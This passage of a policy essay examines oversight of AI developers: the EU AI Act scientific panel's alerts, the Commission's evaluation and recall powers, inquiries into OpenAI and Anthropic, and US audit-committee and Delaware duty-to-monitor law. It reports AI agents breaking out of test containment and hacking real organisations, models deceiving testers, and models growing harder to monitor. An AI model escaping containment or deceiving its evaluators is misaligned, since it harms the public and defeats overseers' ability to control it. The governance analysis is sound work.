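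| What members want | Support needed out of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A public hearing to gather evidence | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Documents from a company | 20 | The AI Office accepts or refuses within two weeks |
| A qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office acts or closes the alert within two weeks |

Suppose a member suspects that a model on sale in Europe could help attackers shut down hospital networks. She can rely on published research or try to get the company's own test results. Only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can request those results. If she gets that role, she needs the backing of 20 members. She must then show that she can't do her task without the documents and is asking for no more than she needs.

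The AI Office weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting trade secrets. It must give reasons for any refusal. It must also report regularly on the requests and its decisions to the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the AI Office approves a request, the Commission formally requests the documents from the company. The AI Office can still withhold them from the panel if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

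Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not seen the documents. Those members would have to trust their three colleagues, much as Anthropic's trustees have to trust whoever summarises a risk report for them. The restriction protects secrets that could be dangerous if leaked, such as a model's methods of attack. But it could make an alert hardest to pass when the best evidence is confidential. The panel could reduce this problem by choosing contributors whom the other members trust, if the Commission agrees to appoint them.

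Once the alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. But it can ask for more information at any point, and the two weeks don't start until it has everything it asked for. If it decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons, although it must give them when it refuses a request for documents.

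An alert from the panel can make the Commission consider a danger but not investigate it. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, from the act's preamble, states that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only help to interpret a law.

### What the Commission can demand from a company

The Commission can ask a company for documents without an alert. If the company's response is not enough to judge whether it is complying with the act, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could clear up a misunderstanding but takes time.

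The European Commission can demand much deeper access than OpenAI has given its embedded assessors. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this may include the source code, the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could watch the tests and might work out what the evaluators suspected.

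The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a further selection process. It must consider any contracts between an expert and the company over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could make it difficult to send METR or Apollo staff to evaluate OpenAI. Companies may also challenge an evaluator's independence. Appointment by the Commission is the panel members' best chance of examining a model directly.

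If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Commission does not need a company's prior agreement to use these powers.

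The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, since

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

The same maximum fine applies to a company that refuses to provide information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking a model evaluation is also "finable on its own". Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. New York's task force had no comparable power, and an agency that didn't name its systems faced no penalty.

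### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Before the Commission had these powers, European officials worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and asked for access to it. Anthropic agreed months later, in June 2026. While the officials waited, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it, IAPP reported. Anthropic may have agreed partly because it expected an order soon, or the two sides may have needed time to work out how to share a dangerous model safely.

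The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer gave the Commission its first occasion to use the powers. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before the powers took effect. The companies handed over some documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A body without the right to demand information would have had only the documents the companies volunteered.

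On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a special meeting of the scientific panel about the first requests. They covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies ran models in environments the models couldn't break out of. The Commission had evidently drafted the requests before the meeting.

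The panel has since contributed its own questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Asking for every case is especially useful because neither the Commission nor the panel has to know about an incident beforehand. Anthropic's first search had missed one of its incidents, and a question limited to the cases it had already disclosed might never have revealed another. A later round of questions in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

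On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could start that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There was no public sign that the Commission had fined either company or demanded access to the models involved.

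There was also no public sign of a qualified alert. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when members discussed the scope of their initial work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. An alert might have added little in cases the Commission was already asking about, so these inquiries are a better test of the Commission's powers than of the panel's. The panel's power will matter more when members see a danger that the Commission has overlooked or would rather not pursue.

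### Does the act cover internal testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence, because the incidents happened during tests. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are put on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. In October legal experts questioned whether the act covered the two companies' tests.

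The argument is strongest for the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, a model OpenAI never intended to release. If the prototype is not a general-purpose model under the act, the scientific panel can't issue an alert about it either. The same gap may limit OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act offers some support for this, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would mean little if the duty began only at release. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models subject to this duty, so the Commission could argue that their risk assessments should have covered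 how they test such models.

OpenAI could answer that Article 55 still applies only to models that meet the act's definition, and that a prototype it never sells does not meet it. That would leave the Commission with only the other models in the tests. The exclusions end when a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission needs to know which models were involved in each incident and whether they were already on sale. It can use its information requests to find out.

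Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real organisations. This argument is probably weaker, because the phrase normally refers to a trial that a developer plans outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its models isolated. Until a court rules, the Commission has a reasonable case about the companies' general risk management and a much weaker one about the prototype alone.

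The exemption makes sense for most research. A university that trains an experimental model and never releases it should not have to prepare a risk report for Brussels. But the exemption rests on the assumption that unreleased models can't affect the public, and a model that can break out of its test environment could affect the public without being released. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for ordinary research and remove it for models above a certain level of hacking ability. Under the present text, a company might reduce its legal exposure by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

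### The panel advises and the Commission decides

The panel could be seen as another advisory council with more detailed rules. The Commission chooses its sixty members, assigns their paid work, runs their secretariat and can close their alerts. The members cannot make the Commission act if it is reluctant or understaffed. The Commission may also have reasons to avoid a confrontation with American companies. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

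There are good reasons to leave the final decision with the Commission. Taking a model off the market could disrupt hospitals, banks and millions of users, and the panel's 60 part-time scientists are not accountable to voters. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. It also has full-time staff who can pursue an inquiry for months.

The EU's division of roles also works better than New York's, where the task force had to get its information from the same city government whose systems it was reviewing. The Commission is asking about companies' failures rather than its own, so it gains little by hiding them from the panel, and it needs the panel's expertise to understand the companies' replies. In a November open letter, The Future Society and other groups argued that the act's most demanding duties still depend on what companies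 declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check those claims. Panel members could do some of that checking as evaluators.

The interests of the panel and the Commission diverge when the Commission is too slow or too cautious, and the rules give the panel little help in that case. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert, but the regulation does not require it to tell the board about an alert it has closed. The secretariat publishes the non-confidential parts of the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation doesn't specify whether these include alerts, so it is unclear whether the public would find out about a closed one.

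Closed alerts would be harder to ignore if the AI Office sent each one to the AI Board with its reasons for closing it. Ministers in 27 countries would then know that a majority of the panel had warned of a danger and that the Commission had decided not to act. Currently, panel members who disagreed with such a decision could resign publicly, but they have signed a declaration of confidentiality, so they could not publish the company documents that had convinced them.

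## Corporate audit committees and the legal duty to monitor

The audit committee of a listed US company, a group of directors who oversee its accounts, can hire outside experts at the company's expense, whereas the EU's scientific panel has no budget for them. Congress strengthened audit committees in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite having a well-qualified one. Delaware courts have also developed a duty for directors to monitor their company's most serious risks, and shareholders can sue directors who make no real attempt to do so. Both sets of rules are more than twenty years old, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

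### What Enron's committee knew

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. For *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gathered more than a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 directors.

Enron's audit committee had six members in 2001. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and only one member seemed unfamiliar with complex accounting. In February 1999 the members heard that some of the company's accounting methods "push limits" and were "at the edge" of acceptability. A Senate subcommittee later counted more than a dozen warning signs over three years. One was an October 2000 presentation to the board's finance committee, which showed that about $27 billion of Enron's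 $60 billion in assets belonged to affiliates outside its published accounts. A year later the directors heard about an anonymous letter from an employee and an $800 million charge against earnings. The directors the subcommittee interviewed had left that meeting thinking the company was on track.

Managers misled the directors on some points, but the subcommittee found that the board had received substantial information. The directors did little with it. Committee meetings lasted an hour or two, and the board did not routinely meet without management. Some directors had financial ties to Enron. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold the company consulting and internal audit services, so it was partly checking its own work and could lose a lot of business if it fell out with managers. The audit committee offered Andersen's staff a chance to speak without management in the room, but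 this is of limited use if the auditors see management as their client.

### The powers in section 301

The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. In April 2003, under Section 301 of the act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) directed the stock exchanges to refuse to list any company whose audit committee does not meet the act's requirements, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. Most of these requirements correspond to a failure at Enron.

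| Requirement | What it means | The position at Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | Members cannot be affiliates of the company or take fees from it beyond their pay as directors | Some directors had other financial ties to the company |
| Control of the auditor | The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to it | The auditor also sold services to management |
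| Complaints channel | Employees can report accounting concerns to the committee confidentially and anonymously | Sherron Watkins, an employee, took her concerns to the chairman, Kenneth Lay |
| Advisers | The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts | Members heard mainly from managers and Andersen |
| Funding | The company must pay the auditor and advisers what the committee considers appropriate | Management supplied the directors' agendas and briefing papers |

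The ban on fees also covers indirect payments, according to FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers*. For example, a director could not avoid it by having the company pay a consultancy the director owns.

Control of the auditor matters most because it changes whom the auditor has to please. An auditor who disagrees with the finance director can take the dispute to the people who decide on next year's contract. The company also can't go without an auditor, because listed companies must publish audited accounts. But Section 301 does not protect committee members from removal. Shareholders can vote them off the board, and the other directors can usually move them to a different committee.

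Anthropic has had to follow these rules since its shares began trading in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said it was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation. As a "controlled company", Anthropic is exempt from the rules for nominating committees but not from those for audit committees. Newly listed companies have up to a year to make every audit committee member independent.

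Section 301 therefore requires Anthropic's directors to control the accountants who audit its books, but it doesn't give them similar control over the people who test the company's models. The complaints channel it requires is for concerns about accounting, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has to use a different one.

### Does independence improve the accounts?

Congress had some evidence linking weak audit committees to fraud. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cited a 1999 study by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of accounting bodies, which examined 200 cases of fraudulent accounts. The companies involved tended to have boards dominated by insiders and audit committees that rarely met. But a study of companies that committed fraud cannot establish how common such committees are at honest companies.

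April Klein, an accounting researcher, made a more direct comparison in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002). Using 692 annual observations of large US companies from the early 1990s, Klein estimated "abnormal accruals", the part of reported profit that depends on accounting adjustments and that a statistical model cannot explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. They were smaller at companies whose audit committees were more independent, and the clearest difference was between committees with and without an independent majority. Klein found no meaningful further benefit from making every member independent, as section 301 requires.

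*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. It found no detectable relationship between the audit committee's independence and the chance of a correction. Corrections were less likely, though, if the board or its audit committee included an independent director with financial expertise. Corrections reveal only errors that somebody has found, so a vigilant committee may prevent some errors and expose others, and the two effects could cancel out in the data.

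Neither study tests section 301 itself, since both use data from before the act. Testing it afterwards is hard because nearly every listed company now has the same kind of committee. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem by comparing companies that had to add outside directors to comply with the new rules against companies that already had enough. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies that were easy for an outsider to understand, and got worse at companies where information was hard to acquire. The study measured business performance, not the quality of accounts.

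These results support a rule against committees full of insiders, but they give little reason to expect much from independence alone. AI developers are among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand. If the pattern carries over to them, independent directors who know little about AI and have poor access to information could do more harm than good. This is a guess based on companies in other industries, but it suggests that a safety committee needs expertise and good information at least as much as independence.

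### How Delaware's duty to monitor began

Section 301 covers accounting, while Delaware's duty to monitor can apply to any risk central to a company, including the safety of its products.

The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle claims that it had illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the company's directors. Managers had assured the directors that the company's contracts were lawful. In 1996 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, approved a modest settlement and thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong. But it said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board.

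A shareholder can now win such a case by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness isn't enough in either case. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), which quotes the case law, the directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or have ignored red flags.

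This is a demanding standard, but a Caremark claim has one advantage for shareholders. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that these clauses do not cover Caremark claims, because courts treat a deliberate failure to monitor as disloyalty to the company.

### Blue Bell's listeria reports

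For more than two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill*, few claims under the duty succeeded in court. The case involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In early 2015, after a listeria outbreak that killed three people, the company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

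In the previous year, managers had received ten reports of listeria that supposedly never reached the board. Jack Marchand, the shareholder who sued, obtained the minutes of that year's board meetings and found no mention of the reports (VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*). The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell argued that it had to comply with food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations.

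In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defence and revived the suit. Compliance with regulations did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety, and food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. According to JD Supra, the opinion suggests that a court may infer a breach if regular board reports contain nothing on a mission-critical issue. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed that Marchand's allegations were true.

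The trial began in February 2026. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive then stopped further testing and sold the products anyway (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). If so, a right to see test results would have helped the directors only until testing stopped. They would also have needed someone, such as the quality control manager, who could tell them that it had stopped.

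The trial ended in March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. It is unclear whether the judge has since ruled. Marchand died in 2022, and his estate took over the case.

### Boeing after the first crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had an audit committee, but shareholders who sued alleged that it concentrated on financial risk. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the full board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the directors. They also alleged that managers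 knew the software could act on a single faulty sensor but had not told the board.

After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and, according to the shareholders, treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let the claims against the directors proceed on both grounds, the missing reporting system and the ignored warning. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

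The court treated the first crash as a warning to the directors. Before the crash, they could plead ignorance, though that was a poor defence because they had no reporting system. Once they knew that an aircraft had crashed and that its software was under suspicion, they had to find out more.

### How little monitoring is enough

Cases like these are still the exception. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats an old description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) compares two later cases that give an idea of how much directors have to do.

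Hackers used the update system of SolarWinds, a software company, to enter the networks of its customers, including federal agencies. The company's board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which met and received briefings but did not report to the full board before the attack. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors because these failures did not amount to bad faith. In 2025 the same court let a claim proceed against the directors of a bankrupt drug company. That board had no committee for compliance with drug regulations and no process for seeing official warning letters, although violations had accumulated for five years.

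A committee that meets and hears briefings can therefore protect directors from liability even if it works badly. This protection has limits. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes a case against Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, whose audit committee failed to act on years of warnings from its auditors. The court refused to accept the appearance of oversight as a defence. But the law still gives companies a much stronger reason to create a committee and keep good minutes than to make sure that the committee changes anything.

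Most cases that survive dismissal end in a settlement. Meta's leaders, for example, agreed to a $190 million settlement in a case about the privacy scandal involving the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes the risk of such costs as a lesson to companies. It also reports that Delaware has restricted investors' access to internal documents, partly in response to these suits. This could make it harder for shareholders to find out what a board knew.

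### Applying the duty to an AI developer

No Delaware court had applied the duty to monitor to AI by February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision on the subject. WilmerHale, the firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, expects courts to treat AI as mission critical at companies whose core products depend on it.

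Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to argue that the behaviour of their models is a side issue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at the core of its business plan. *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors who allow such development need a system for finding out whether it is under control. The case against them would be strongest if advisers had warned that a design choice, such as switching off permanent logs, would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors had gone ahead without asking for safeguards. The article acknowledges that no court had yet called the controllability of AI mission critical, and that nobody had brought such a case.

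Delaware courts are reluctant to punish directors for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk, but they are more willing when a company has broken the law or endangered the public. California's SB 53 could therefore help a plaintiff, because it places legal duties on developers of the most advanced models. They must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A breach would not prove bad faith, but directors who knew about it and did nothing would be in a much weaker position.

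Shareholders might sue an AI company's directors after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If the board had a safety committee that received regular briefings, a claim that it had no reporting system would probably fail, as it did in the SolarWinds case. The shareholders would then have to show that the directors had known of earlier warnings. If staff had never passed those warnings on, the directors could truthfully say they had not ignored them. The directors would have a weaker defense after a second break-in, because the first would have put them on notice, as the crash in Indonesia did for Boeing's board.

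Executives may be easier to hold liable than directors in such a case. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must also monitor their own areas and report serious warnings to the board. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) calls this extension debated but significant. A head of security who deliberately kept a containment failure from the directors could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

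AI developers also use AI to monitor their models. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera (2026) argues that courts would ask whether directors had made a sustained effort to understand the algorithm's role, whether anyone checked that it worked, and whether its alerts reached people who could act, rather than judge the algorithm's quality. In a case about the Hugging Face break-in, a court following this approach would ask whether OpenAI had any way to tell its directors that its monitoring system was not running on the tests.

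Even a successful suit would do little to stop a dangerous model, so the duty to monitor is more useful as a threat that makes directors ask questions before harm occurs. The Blue Bell trial started eleven years after the outbreak. Damages normally go to the company, because directors owe their duty to it, and the public's losses count only as far as they cost the company money. A plaintiff must also generally have owned shares when the directors failed in their duty, so someone who bought Anthropic stock on its first day of trading could not sue over how the board handled the incidents the company had disclosed in July.

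### Auditing without agreed standards

The main objection to using audit committees as a model for AI safety is that accountants work to agreed standards, while model evaluators have few. US companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect and discipline their auditors. Agreed standards make it possible to establish that a company's accounts are wrong. Enron's auditor, Andersen, recommended an accounting method for some of the company's partnerships and later decided that it broke the rules. Enron then had to cut its reported shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

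Nothing similar can yet happen with a safety case. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate in October, but no accepted rule determines how much would have been enough. The US government's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, and developers write their own safety policies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests, which also makes it hard for standards to develop from practice.

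The powers in section 301 do not depend on accounting standards. A safety committee could choose its own evaluators, decide what they examine, pay them and hear from employees in confidence, even if experts disagreed about every test. Enron's directors had standards to rely on and still failed, partly because their auditor depended on management. Control over the evaluator may matter more where standards are missing, because an AI company that hires its own evaluators can leave the most awkward questions out of the contract, whereas an auditor has to check certain things whoever pays the fee.

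This reply is more convincing about how a committee gets evidence than about how it acts on it. Directors who learn that a model sometimes deceives its testers must decide for themselves how much deception is too much, and managers who want to launch can always argue for a higher limit. The committee could reduce this problem by setting its limits before the tests, when nobody knows which limit would delay a product.

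Apart from any standards, an audit committee has leverage because its auditor can refuse to sign the accounts, which would cause the company serious problems with its stock exchange and investors. An AI developer whose outside evaluator refuses to endorse a model can usually release it anyway. Legislators could change this before experts agree on standards by requiring a published opinion from an evaluator whom the board's safety committee has chosen. The opinion would have to list what the evaluator tested and what the company did not let it see.
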